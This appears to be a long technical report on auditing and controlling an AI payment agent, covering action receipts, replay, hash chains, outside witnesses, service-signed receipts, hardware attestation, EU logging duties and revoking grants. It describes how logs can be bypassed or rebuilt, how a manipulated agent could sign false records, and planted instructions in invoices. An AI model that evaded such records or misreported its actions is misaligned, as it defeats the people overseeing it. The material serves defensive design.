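With the right records, the city can repeat a decision instead of taking the log's word for it. An AgentBound receipt contains the request, a reference to the grant, the version number and hash of the owner's rules, an identifier for the site action contract, the three judgments and the outcome. The agent signs it, and then the service signs over both the content and the agent's signature. To replay the decision, a checker:

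1. verifies both signatures;
2. fetches the stored rules and compares them with the receipt;
3. runs the recorded request through those rules;
4. compares the result with the recorded outcome.

For the payment on 13 November, policy 7 returns "permit", which matches the result on the receipt. Policy 8 would return "review", and neither that result nor the policy's hash would match the receipt.

Replay requires keeping every policy version for as long as anyone may question a payment made under it. Replay is also less reliable for anything the receipt identifies only by a label. AgentBound's receipt format includes a hash only for the owner's rules, although Kaul and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that receipts include hashes of all three sets of rules. If a payment vendor rewrote its site contract under the same identifier, the replay would use the wrong text.

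The log must also store the inputs to each decision. The month's total was $18,900 when the decision point evaluated the payment, and it changed minutes later. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a check of a past action can find that the action complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record lacks a field needed to tell. If the city requires approval for the first payment to a new supplier, the log must record whether each payment was the first to that supplier. Before adopting a rule, the city should confirm that its log holds every fact the rule uses.

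The evaluator must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) relies on this to let outsiders re-evaluate a decision from recorded facts. Wu and colleagues bar the evaluator from consulting any clock, network source, random number or AI model that is not a declared input, so the time of the decision is an input, just as the amount is.

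Open Policy Agent is more permissive, as its rules can call functions that fetch data from the web. It can log the results for later replay, but it drops them if they make the log entry too large. Decisions that drew on the most outside data may therefore be the hardest to repeat. The city can avoid this by collecting the facts first and passing them in as input. If an AI model judges whether an invoice matches a delivery record, its answer should also be stored as an input, since the model may answer differently next time.

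*Actions with Receipts* (2026) separates checking a saved record from rerunning the policy. An intact record can still fail the rerun, for instance if the evaluator had a bug that has since been fixed. This is a reason to keep the old release of the evaluator as well as the old rules.

A successful replay proves that the recorded result follows from the recorded rules and inputs, but not that the inputs were true. The city could also use replay before a policy takes effect, for example by running October's payments through policy 8 to count how many more would need the officer's approval.

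### Changes beneath an unchanged policy

An agent can change while its policy stays the same. The operator might switch models or edit the agent's instructions, or a vendor might rewrite a tool description, the text that explains to a model what a tool does and how to call it. Suppose a payment tool used to take amounts in cents and now takes dollars. An agent that still sends 420000 for a $4,200 invoice is requesting $420,000. The decision point should refuse, but the grant and policy alone would not explain why a reliable agent had started making such requests.

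In the Delegation Receipt Protocol, Nelson has the officer's signature cover hashes of these components:

| Component | Field | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Required | The action fails |
| Model, with its instructions and settings | Optional | The action fails, but the user can approve a provider's update |
| All tool descriptions | Optional | The action fails |

The model measurement is:

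m = SHA-256(model name ‖ model version ‖ H(instructions) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(receipt))

Including the receipt ties the measurement m to one grant. The receipt also contains m, so this is circular if taken literally. A program would have to leave m out when it hashes the receipt.

If the model's version changes but its name does not, the protocol treats the change as a provider's update, and by default the agent stops until the user approves. If the name, instructions or settings change, the protocol treats the change as a malicious substitution and always blocks the action. The measurement uses the model's name and version label, not its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so it would not detect a provider altering the weights without changing the label.

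An exact hash also changes after harmless edits. If the operator corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions on 20 November, the officer has to sign a new grant. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes this trade-off. Tying a grant to an exact hash of the agent's state catches every change but rejects many harmless ones. Tying it only to the list of tools allows harmless changes but also misses some that matter, such as a change in how the system enforces its limits.

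A tool can also change its behaviour while its description stays the same. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* says that descriptions must be updated when behaviour changes, but a hash of the description cannot show that someone forgot to update it.

The city could reasonably require a new signature when the model or the payment tool changes, and record the other versions in each action receipt. The decision point enforces the dollar limits whichever model is running, so a small change to the instructions mostly affects choices within those limits.

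Nelson's format has no standard field for the city's own policy version, so the action receipt has to record it. The omission suits a quarterly grant, because policy 8 can replace policy 7 without a new signature.

### A zero-knowledge prototype

To replay a decision, the checker must see the inputs, which the city may not want to show to a bank or another city. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. With such a proof, the bank could in principle confirm that a payment satisfies the city's policy without learning what else the city has spent that month.

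Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández presented a prototype at RootedCON Madrid, a security conference, and published a journal article about it in September 2026. In the prototype, the agent's computer holds private facts about the agent, a secret key and the planned action. It produces a proof that the key matches the agent's public identifier, that the planned action matches a published hash, and that the facts and planned action satisfy the policy. A gateway verifies the proof, then checks that it is recent and that nobody has used it before.

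The policy is a circuit, a fixed set of 531 arithmetic conditions. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, producing a proof took 352 milliseconds on average and checking it took 309, including program startup. The proof is 805 bytes. That would be fast and small enough for an agent that makes 40 payments a month, but the figures come from one small circuit. Computing a SHA-256 hash inside a circuit usually takes tens of thousands of conditions, so this one probably relies on software outside the proof to link the plan to its hash.

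The formal model includes the versioned policy identifier, so a proof made under policy 7 would fail under policy 8. The prototype leaves the identifier out, and the paper lists this part as "Partial / not fully implemented". The prototype's policy is fixed inside the circuit, so a checker can tell one version from another only by the key used to verify the proof. The city would have to keep a signed record of which key belongs to which policy. Lowering a threshold would mean building a new circuit and, with the prototype's proof system, repeating a setup procedure that outsiders must trust.

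The prototype also doesn't commit to the circumstances of the decision, such as the state of the account. Nor can it prove that the agent carried out the approved plan, so a proof from 23:58 would not establish what the bank paid at 00:03. Nobody has independently audited the circuit. The city's own auditor can see the inputs anyway, so for that auditor, stored policies and replay prove more with a simpler system.

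## Recording what the agent did

An auditor can replay a decision only if the city kept an action receipt, a record of the request, the facts behind it and the result. AARM, the specification Errico published in February 2026, is a useful starting point because it lists what every receipt must contain.

### The contents of an action receipt

Under AARM, a receipt must contain:

- the action, with its tool, operation, parameters and time;
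- the context, meaning a session identifier and the facts gathered up to the decision;
- the identities of the person, the service account and the agent, with the permissions each had at that moment;
- the decision, the policy that matched and the reason;
- any approval, with the approver's identity, answer and time;
- any deferral, with its reason and how and when it ended;
- the outcome, including error details;
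- a signature that anyone with the public key can check offline.

An action's parameters are easy to leave out of the record. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an IETF working-group draft on agent authorization sets seven minimum fields for audit records. These include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A city that kept only the minimum could show that its agent had created a payment, but not who received it.

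AARM's list lacks two things the city needs, the authority identifier and a hash of the policy text. It does require the identity of the person behind the action, but one person may have signed several grants, and an agent may work for several people. On Friday 20 November, the payment agent pays a mowing contractor $2,000 for clearing leaves outside city hall. The contractor is on the finance officer's approved list and also works for the parks department. If the parks director has given the agent a grant with a $2,000 ceiling, the payment fits both grants. A receipt for it might look like this, with invented names and values:

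```
{
  "receiptNumber": 73,
  "authorityId": "rec_...",
  "action": {
    "tool": "payment-system",
    "operation": "create-payment",
    "parameters": {"invoice": "2319", "supplier": "0182",
                   "account": "...", "amount": "2000.00",
                   "currency": "USD"},
    "time": "2026-11-20T10:15:02-05:00"
  },
  "context": {"session": "nov20-a", "paidThisMonth": "33100.00",
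              "deliveryRecord": "0771"},
  "identity": {"person": "finance-officer",
               "service": "payments-gateway",
               "agent": "payment-agent",
               "role": "pay-approved-suppliers"},
  "decision": {"result": "ALLOW", "policy": "policy-8",
               "policyHash": "sha256:...",
               "reason": "within grant, below approval threshold"},
  "approval": null,
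  "outcome": "pending",
  "previousReceipt": "sha256:...",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The "authorityId" is the identifier the system computed when the officer signed grant 17. An auditor can use it to find the delegation receipt, check the officer's signature and compare the $2,000 with the $5,000 ceiling. The auditor can also check the $40,000 monthly limit by adding up the completed payments on every November receipt with the same identifier.

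The outcome is "pending" because the system writes this receipt before it instructs the bank, so that a crash halfway through still leaves a trace. A second receipt, citing the first, should record the bank's answer. Otherwise the record has the same gap that Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes in the company's toolkit for governing agents. The toolkit's audit trail records what the agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded in the outside world. If the contractor has closed its account, the bank may return the money two days later, and a single receipt written on Friday would still show that the payment had gone through.

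### Why refusals need receipts

Errico requires a signed receipt for every requested action, whether it goes ahead, is denied or is deferred. The receipt for a $5,200 invoice would have the same fields, with "DENY" as the result and the $5,000 ceiling as the reason. When a deferred action goes ahead or times out, the system must write a follow-up receipt with the final decision.

A log of only completed actions would leave out some of the most useful warnings. If the agent tries ten times in one afternoon to change a supplier's bank details, and the decision point refuses each time, no money moves and no supplier complains. The city should still want to know about the attempts, because someone may have planted instructions in an invoice.

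Refusals are also evidence that the check was running. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action when no policies are loaded, and that a dashboard can still show the agent as governed. If an agent has no refusals in a quarter, it may have behaved well, or the rules may have been missing. The city can find out by submitting a test request that must fail, such as a $5,001 payment, and checking for a receipt that records the refusal.

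### Who signs, and who could lie

A signature shows which key signed a receipt. The receipt's value as evidence depends on who controls that key and whether they have a reason to lie.

In some schemes, the acting agent signs its own receipts. A manipulated agent can then sign a false account or skip the receipt, and so can the operator, which usually holds the agent's keys. The receipt is still useful as a record of what the agent reported, for instance when two companies' agents disagree about an order.

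In AARM, the operator's gateway checks each action and writes the receipt, and the agent has no part in writing it. This guards against a manipulated agent but not a dishonest operator, because Errico treats the gateway, its keys and the machines beneath it as trusted, and accepts that a compromise there undermines every guarantee.

The gateway can also record only what passes through it. Errico notes that it misses direct web requests, raw database connections and commands run on the agent's own computer. Recording inside the agent's software covers more kinds of action, but faulty or malicious code can go around the recorder. Monitoring from the operating system is the hardest to evade, but it would record a network connection rather than the action "pay invoice 2319".

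The agent and the gateway can both sign each receipt, so that neither can invent one without the other. This adds little when one operator holds both keys, but it adds more when, for example, a software company runs the agent and a city runs the gateway, since the two would have to collude. Ganesan proposes a related design in which a separate program signs records with its own key, never the agent's. Actions that need no credential, such as edits to local files, are reported to this program only by the agent's software, and the program labels those records to show that.

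If the service, here a bank, signs a receipt for each instruction it receives, neither the agent nor the operator can forge one. The bank could still lie, alone or together with the operator. Its receipts also leave out requests that the gateway refuses, because those never reach the bank.

| Signer | Who could lie undetected | What has no receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent, or whoever controls it | Anything the agent leaves out |
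| Operator's gateway | The operator | Actions that bypass the gateway |
| Agent and gateway | An operator that holds both keys, or two parties that collude | Actions that bypass the gateway, if the agent is silent too |
| Service | The service, alone or with the operator | Refusals at the gateway, and actions elsewhere |

No single signer covers everything the city needs. The gateway has to sign for refusals, and the bank is the better witness to payments.

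### Receipts signed by the service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, makes the case for the service as signer. He compares the idea to a notary, who is present at an event but independent of the parties, and presents a protocol called Sello that works this way. If the city's bank adopted it, the $2,000 payment would go as follows:

1. The city's access token for the agent includes the city's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs the token, so the agent cannot swap in another key.
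2. The bank checks the token and makes or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a short receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the city can read it, and signs the encrypted text.
5. The bank submits it to a public log, which returns a proof of entry.
6. Later, the city computes the hash of the token, searches the log for it, checks the bank's signature and decrypts the receipt.

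The token's hash is similar to the authority identifier, but it identifies a token instead of a grant. If the city issues a new credential for every payment, it must store each credential's hash with the corresponding grant, or it won't be able to find its own receipts. It must also keep the original requests, because the bank's receipt contains only their hashes.

Someone who stole the bank's signing key could backdate a receipt. Sello therefore relies on the time the log assigns to an entry and rejects anything logged after the bank revoked the key. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation would still pass.

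Figuera compares Sello with seven other schemes, most of them vendors' or individuals' projects:

| Scheme | Who signs | Encrypted to the owner | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | No | No |
| Agent Passport System | The agent | No | No |
| Pipelock | A program running beside the agent | No | No |
| Farley's Internet-Draft | A proxy between agent and service | No | No |
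| Attested Intelligence | The operator's proxy | No | Partial |
| AgentROA | The operator's gateway | No | Yes |
| Signet | Both sides of the call | Partial | No |
| Sello | The service | Yes | Yes |

He chose the criteria and designed the only scheme that meets them all, so the table is more useful as a guide to who signs than as a ranking. He also seems harsh on Signet, scoring it "no" for signing by the receiving service although he describes a version in which the called server signs its responses with its own key.

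Receipts take little computing time or storage. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the action's size, so the city's 40 payments a month would need under 20 kilobytes. Figuera estimates that an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests used a stand-in for the public log, so they leave out the time to submit a receipt over the network, which he suggests doing in the background.

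The larger obstacle is persuading anyone to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and concedes that services have no reason to issue such receipts yet. He suggests that regulators could require them, or that payment networks could settle only transactions that have a receipt. Participants would also need a trustworthy directory of services' keys. Sello currently uses a signed file for this. A city that lost its decryption key could no longer read any of its past receipts.

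The bank statement already gives the city a record that its operator cannot write. It doesn't identify the agent or the grant, but the gateway can put the receipt number in the payment's reference field. Staff can then match each receipt to a line on the statement and each line to a receipt. For payments, this gives the city much of what Sello is meant to provide. It doesn't cover actions inside the city's own systems, such as changing a database record, where there may be no outside party to witness them.

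### What a hash chain misses

The city's receipts form a hash chain, so anyone who edits receipt 40 alone breaks the link to receipt 41.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain of this kind with 500 tampering attempts, including edits, deletions, reordering and forged hashes, and the check caught all of them. But the simulated attacker did not have the chain's secret key. The operator of a gateway normally does, so the result applies to an intruder who reaches the log file but not to the company that writes it.

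Whoever holds the only copy can still rebuild the chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes this weakness in an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and writes its actions to a chained file. Anyone can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission, but it will still pass if the vendor deletes a day of embarrassing entries and rebuilds the chain. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first 70 receipts of a 73-receipt chain are already a valid chain.

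Kuan's remedy is to have an outside witness regularly store the number of records and the latest hash. The witness has to be someone the checker trusts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs in general, since a log that the operator runs still leaves everyone relying on the operator. Kuan has an interest in the argument because he hopes to sell a hosted witness service, but the city's external auditor could do the job at almost no cost.

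A witness still cannot detect a receipt that nobody wrote. Auditors have long treated these as separate questions, as Zhao notes. One is whether recorded events happened, and the other is whether the record includes every event. The second needs a comparison with a record that someone else keeps:

| What the operator does | Chain alone | Chain and witness | Chain, witness and bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
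| Edits receipt 40 and leaves the rest | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Edits receipt 40 and rebuilds the chain | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Cuts off the last three receipts | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Makes a payment without a receipt | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Writes a receipt for a payment that never happened | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| Leaves out a refusal | Missed | Missed | Missed |

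The witness results apply only to receipts written before the witness stored its hash. If it stores a hash at 6 pm each day, the operator can rewrite any receipt written since 6 pm the day before. Ganesan shortens this window by attaching the latest hash to every request the agent sends, so each service the agent uses becomes a witness. His signing program also sends a signed signal at intervals, so if an administrator switches the program off, the missing signals will show that it stopped.

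*Hearsay* (2026) applies the comparison to the software around a model. This software always has to call the model and act on its surroundings. A separate process logs every request to the model and every reply. One check finds events that appear only in this second log, and another finds events that appear only in the software's own record. The comparison has to be mechanical. Readers given both records judged no better than readers given only one, partly because most of what they cited from the second log was the agent's own words.

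The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest for the city to fix. A receipt for a refused request exists only if the gateway wrote it, so the city should run the gateway itself or at least keep a separate log of the requests that reach the gateway.

### Proving that a receipt is in a log

With a single chain, a witness must process every entry to confirm that one receipt is in the log. Public logs instead arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each receipt, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that receipt 73 is included, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker hashes the receipt, hashes the result together with each neighbouring hash in turn, and compares the final hash with the root.

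A tree with n entries has about log₂ n levels, and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes:

proof size ≈ ⌈log₂ n⌉ × 32 bytes

For a million entries, log₂ n is 19.9, so the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A Sello receipt and its proof from a million-entry log would together take about 1.1 kilobytes.

The checker also needs the right root, because a dishonest log operator could show the city one tree and its auditor another, each with valid proofs. Public logs guard against this by having independent witnesses sign the root, so everyone can confirm they see the same tree. Web browsers already rely on such logs, under a system called Certificate Transparency, to detect wrongly issued website certificates.

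A proof of entry also does not show that the log returned every matching receipt. In Figuera's example, a log holds 20 matching receipts but returns only ten, each with a valid proof. He suggests that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, that services submit receipts to several logs, or that the owner download the whole log and search it. Downloading the whole log can be practical, because a million Sello receipts would take up less than half a gigabyte.

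### TRACE and hardware evidence

If a software company runs the gateway, the city may want evidence of which software and policy the gateway is using. Remote attestation can supply some of that evidence. *RFC 9334* (RFC Editor, 2023) describes a process in which a trusted component measures other components and signs the measurements, and someone else judges whether they are acceptable. On server processors that support this, the processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The city can compare that hash with the hash of the gateway version it approved.

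TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed format for such evidence about AI agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of TRACE so that no single vendor controls the format.

The sample record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the page for the project's Python package, happens to describe a payment agent. Its main fields would apply to the city like this:

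| Field | What it would record for the city |
|---|---|
| Subject | The payment agent's identity |
| Model | The provider, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | The type of processor and its measurement of the software |
| Policy | The hash of policy 8's rules, and whether the system enforced them |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the agent's tool calls, and how many there were |
| Appraisal | A verifier's judgment of the hardware evidence |
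| Transparency | The record's address in a public log |

This closes part of the gap left by a gateway's own signature. If an operator kept using policy 7 after 15 November, the record would contain the wrong policy hash, and altering the gateway would change its measurement.

TRACE provides narrower evidence than some of its promoters suggest. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to limit agents' actions and prove afterwards what they were (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). But the sample record holds only a hash and a count of the tool calls, so the city would still need the full transcript to learn what they were. The record also has no field for the officer or the grant, and the processor cannot verify that an invoice was genuine, that the work took place or that the bank paid.

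Another limit is that the measurement usually describes the software at launch, and an attacker may change its behaviour hours later. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft specification, addresses this problem and says that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". The hardware can also fail. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, which would let an attacker sign false evidence. The operator may own the machine and so have the same physical access.

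TRACE is also at an early stage, and PyPI lists version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which is weak evidence of how many organisations use it because automated systems download packages repeatedly. A city that runs its own gateway would gain more from an outside witness and its bank statements than from TRACE. TRACE makes more sense when a vendor runs the gateway and the city has no other way to see inside it.

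### Privacy and retention

Receipts accumulate personal data. They may include a sole trader's name and bank account, the names of employees who signed for deliveries, and the exact times when the officer approved payments. An append-only log makes this worse, because removing an entry breaks the chain.

The usual solution is to keep the details in an ordinary database and only their hashes in the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends this for sensitive records. The city should mix a random value into each hash to keep anyone from guessing the details. To erase a record, the city deletes the details and the random value, which leaves the hash chain intact. Whether the remaining hash counts as personal data depends on whether anyone can link it to a person.

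Redaction is less dependable. Halo-record hashes the values an agent passes to its tools and keeps a redacted summary, according to Help Net Security. It finds sensitive data by matching common patterns, which should catch a card number but could easily miss a remark about an employee's illness in the notes on an invoice.

In Sello, outsiders can still see which service signed an encrypted receipt and which token it belongs to, so they could count the city's dealings with its bank. Anyone who obtains the token can find all its receipts but cannot read them. Figuera therefore requires tokens that nobody could guess.

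In deciding how long to keep receipts, the city has to weigh privacy against how late a dispute is likely to arise. Six months of receipts would not cover an annual audit. Many payment disputes and fraud cases surface years later, so it is sensible to keep receipts as long as the city's other financial records. A seven-year-old receipt is of little use if the city deleted grant 17 after three years, so the city has to keep everything a receipt depends on for the same period, including the grant, the policy text, the public keys and the dates on which it revoked any of them.

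Receipts should also survive the failure of the machine that wrote them. Kuan told Help Net Security that the agent in July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took roughly 17,600 actions over five days, and that investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. A gateway that copied each receipt to separate storage immediately after signing it would avoid much of that loss.

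The signatures may weaken over long periods. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute, argues in the Linux Foundation's announcement that attestation records need protection against future quantum computers for as long as anyone keeps them. An entry in a public log also helps, because it shows that a signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

### The EU's logging duty

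Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic event logging throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties have not started yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, now sets these dates:

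| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A European city's payment agent would probably fall outside these categories, because paying suppliers' invoices is not a listed use. It would fall within them if the city also let it decide who qualifies for welfare benefits, which Annex III lists. Data protection law applies alongside the Act, so the duty to keep logs does not let a city keep personal details without limit.

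Even where it applies, Article 12 requires less than a court or an auditor might want. It does not mention signatures, hash chains or outside witnesses, and a file the operator can edit might satisfy its wording. Zhao adds that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. A city that wants to show who authorised a payment would need to add the authority identifier on its own initiative.

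## Ending or changing a grant

Grant 17 expires at the end of 31 December, which the payment system can enforce with only a clock. Other endings depend on someone noticing a change and on notification of it reaching every system that accepts the agent's requests.

| What ends the authority | Example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 31 December passes | Nothing, because the system compares dates |
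| Finished task | A roof repair is complete | Someone closes the task in a record that the decision point reads |
| Withdrawal | The officer suspects that someone has manipulated the agent | The officer signs a withdrawal, and every gateway applies it |
| Change in post or powers | The officer leaves, or the council lowers the officer's limit | The city updates its records, and the decision point checks them |
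| Loss of supervision | The officer is in hospital | Someone establishes this and takes over |

Nobody can edit a signed grant, so changing its terms means withdrawing it and signing another. If the officer signs a new grant with a $2,000 ceiling but leaves grant 17 active, the agent can still pay $5,000 by naming grant 17 in its request. The month's total must also carry over. If the agent has already paid $30,000 and the new grant starts from zero, the agent could pay $70,000 that month.

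A suspicion may turn out to be wrong, so the city needs a way to pause an agent as well. Surapani and colleagues give agent identities four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. They would keep a retired agent's records. Their triggers for withdrawal include a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of requests, a change of model and a completed task.

### Credentials that outlast their purpose

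If the officer lets another agent buy materials for the library roof until 31 December and the builders finish on 20 November, the agent can still buy roof tiles for the next 41 days. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft threat model calls this "ghost execution". The credential is valid and the policy check passes, but the reason for the grant no longer applies. Enforcement points can't detect this because they have no record of whether the task is finished.

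The draft therefore treats an expiry date as a practical control on stale grants, and argues that authority should end when the reason for it ends. For the roof, the decision point could check that the purchase order is still open. The city's accounts system probably records this already, but the check works only if someone closes the order promptly.

### When the officer leaves

On Tuesday 1 December, the finance officer leaves for another job. A city might treat the grant as belonging to the post, so the successor inherits it, or as the officer's personal choice, which lapses. This should be written into the grant. Ending the grant when the officer leaves is safer, provided the successor signs a new one in time to keep suppliers paid.

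In Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, each agent can have a sponsor, a person who is accountable for it. Microsoft warns that when a sponsor leaves, the agent by default passes to the sponsor's manager and keeps its permissions, and nobody is notified unless the organisation has set up alerts. Microsoft offers workflow tasks that email the manager and any cosponsors. The transfer records a new accountable person, but that person may have no authority to delegate payments.

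The Delegation Receipt Protocol can check whether the officer's own authority has changed since signing. A receipt can contain a hash of the officer's roles, groups, entitlements and attributes at signing. Before each action, the verifier hashes the current facts and compares the two hashes. If they differ, the action goes ahead by default with a flag asking for fresh authorisation, and software must not block it because of the flag alone. The agent could therefore keep paying bills after the officer left. The officer can prevent this by choosing "block" when signing the grant.

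Under "block", any change to the hashed facts about the officer stops the agent, even one as minor as joining the pensions committee, so the city should hash only the officer's post and payment powers. The check runs only if the receipt contains the hash and the calling software supplies the current facts, so those facts should come from the city's payment system, not the agent's operator.

Someone other than the officer must also be able to withdraw the grant. One part of Nelson's draft requires users to sign a withdrawal with the key that signed the grant, but a departed officer may have taken or destroyed that key. Another part also accepts withdrawals from the operator or an authority named in advance. The city should name an authority, such as the city clerk.

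*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens and requires a new login. That would help with any agent still using tokens in the officer's name. An agent with its own identity may hold other tokens, so the city also needs a list of the officer's grants.

### Three ways to deliver the news

Web browsers have long had the same problem with website certificates, which sometimes need to be withdrawn before they expire. One solution was the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser check a certificate's status with its issuer in real time. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes lists of withdrawn certificates instead. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the issuer which site a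 visitor was viewing.

Another reason was the resources needed to answer the requests. The security researcher Scott Helme put the load at about 137,000 requests a second, of which 18,000 got past the cache to Let's Encrypt's own servers. ISRG, the parent body of Let's Encrypt, also notes that most OCSP software "fails open", meaning it carries on when it gets no answer. That keeps websites working during an outage, but it lets an attacker who can block the query use a withdrawn certificate.

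Published lists use few resources by comparison. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* by Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), a web standard published by W3C, uses one bit per credential. The default list covers 131,072 credentials in 16 kilobytes, and W3C notes that it compresses well because most of the bits are zero. *Token Status List (TSL)* by Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), a similar IETF format that is approved and awaiting publication, lets the publisher state how long a service may keep a copy. During the review, an IESG member questioned why the draft recommended but did not require fetching a fresh copy after that time.

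An issuer does not need to give notice that it has withdrawn a short-lived credential, because it can refuse renewal and the credential will soon expire. The web is also moving toward short-lived certificates. According to the security publisher Feisty Duck, the forum that sets certificate rules made OCSP optional in 2023, required revocation lists and allowed short-lived certificates. Feisty Duck's newsletter recommends certificates that last six days.

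| Method | Longest delay | Cost | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | Its lifetime, plus the age of the issuer's information | Regular renewals | The agent stops when its credential expires |
| Live check | Seconds, plus any caching | A query for each action, and a service that is always available | The system must either refuse or fail open |
| Published list | The permitted age of a copy | One small file for many users | The old copy works until it is too old, then the system must refuse or fail open |

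A live check before each payment is the best choice for the city. At 40 payments a month, it takes 40 queries, while renewing a 15-minute credential around the clock takes 2,880 renewals in 30 days. The city runs the staff directory itself, so the queries reveal nothing to outsiders. If the directory doesn't answer, the payment can wait. Published lists would suit a bank that accepts agents from hundreds of cities.

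### Twenty minutes after the officer leaves

Suppose instead that the city uses credentials that last 15 minutes, and the service that issues them caches the officer's status for five minutes. The officer's post ends at 09:00 on 1 December, and the staff directory changes at the same time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just before 09:00 | The issuer looks up the officer and stores "in post" |
| 09:00 | The officer's post ends |
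| Just before 09:05 | The issuer relies on the stored answer and renews the agent's credential |
| Just before 09:20 | The last credential expires |

Without the monthly limit, an agent making one $2,900 payment a minute could therefore continue for 20 minutes and pay $58,000. Each payment is below policy 8's $3,000 approval threshold. The monthly limit reset that morning, so it stops the agent after 13 payments totaling $37,700. A fourteenth would bring the total to $40,600, which is over the limit.

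Cutting the delay helps only if the directory is up to date. If the personnel office records the departure on Friday, the agent can keep acting for three extra days, and the dollar limit is the city's main protection.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, generalises the calculation. The number of actions an agent can take after withdrawal is at most its speed multiplied by the lifetime of its credential, so a delay that is harmless with a human clerk can be serious with software. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent taking 100 actions per time step:

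| Method | Actions after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Credential lasting 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Check on use | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice, taking five steps to arrive | 500 |
| Credential limited to 50 uses | 50 |

These results mostly follow from the settings, but they show why South also recommends limiting the number of uses. A credential good for five payments would cap the loss at $14,500, however fast the agent worked. This works only if the issuer checks the officer's current status at every renewal. If the issuer cached that status for five minutes, a fast agent could use up its five payments and renew repeatedly before 09:05.

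### Withdrawal through a chain

When agents narrow tokens offline, no central service has a record of every token, so South calls withdrawing a grant down the chain "largely unsolved". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens that each agent must renew, but renewal takes longer the deeper the chain. Each token should also expire no later than its parent, or the delays before a withdrawal takes effect will add up.

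Nelson lets whoever withdraws a grant choose whether the withdrawal extends to the helpers. If it does not, their receipts remain valid, and the repairs helper can keep paying after the payment agent has stopped. This option is useful for removing one faulty agent from the middle of a chain, but wrong when the officer's own authority has ended. Pidlisnyi requires every withdrawal to extend to all the grants below the withdrawn one. The system signs a record for each of these and then a completion record, and nobody may treat the withdrawal as finished until the completion record exists.

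Ending a grant is more complicated when agents share a helper. Suppose the parks director's agent also uses the repairs helper, which uses a photo-checking agent at an outside company. If the payment agent stops using the helper, a simple cascade would disable both the helper and the photo checker, although the parks department still needs them. A cascade limited to the city's own systems would leave the outside photo checker enabled even when nobody else was using it.

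Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose access only if every valid path to it used the withdrawn link. If G is the network of delegations and e is the withdrawn link:

agents that lose access = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

"Reach" means all the agents that a chain of valid links connects to a trusted starting point, such as an officer. The repairs helper and photo checker are still reachable through the parks director, so they keep their access. If both departments withdraw at once, the system must remove both links before it recalculates reach. If it calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately and combined the results, the helper would stay active, because neither withdrawal alone cuts it off.

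In 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, a cascade disabled shared agents in all 320 cases where they had another valid path, while VERA's rule kept them enabled. The runs repeated 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 of them with shared agents, so they don't measure how common the problem is in practice. The rule also assumes that either department can authorise the helper alone. If both had to agree, one withdrawal should be enough to stop it.

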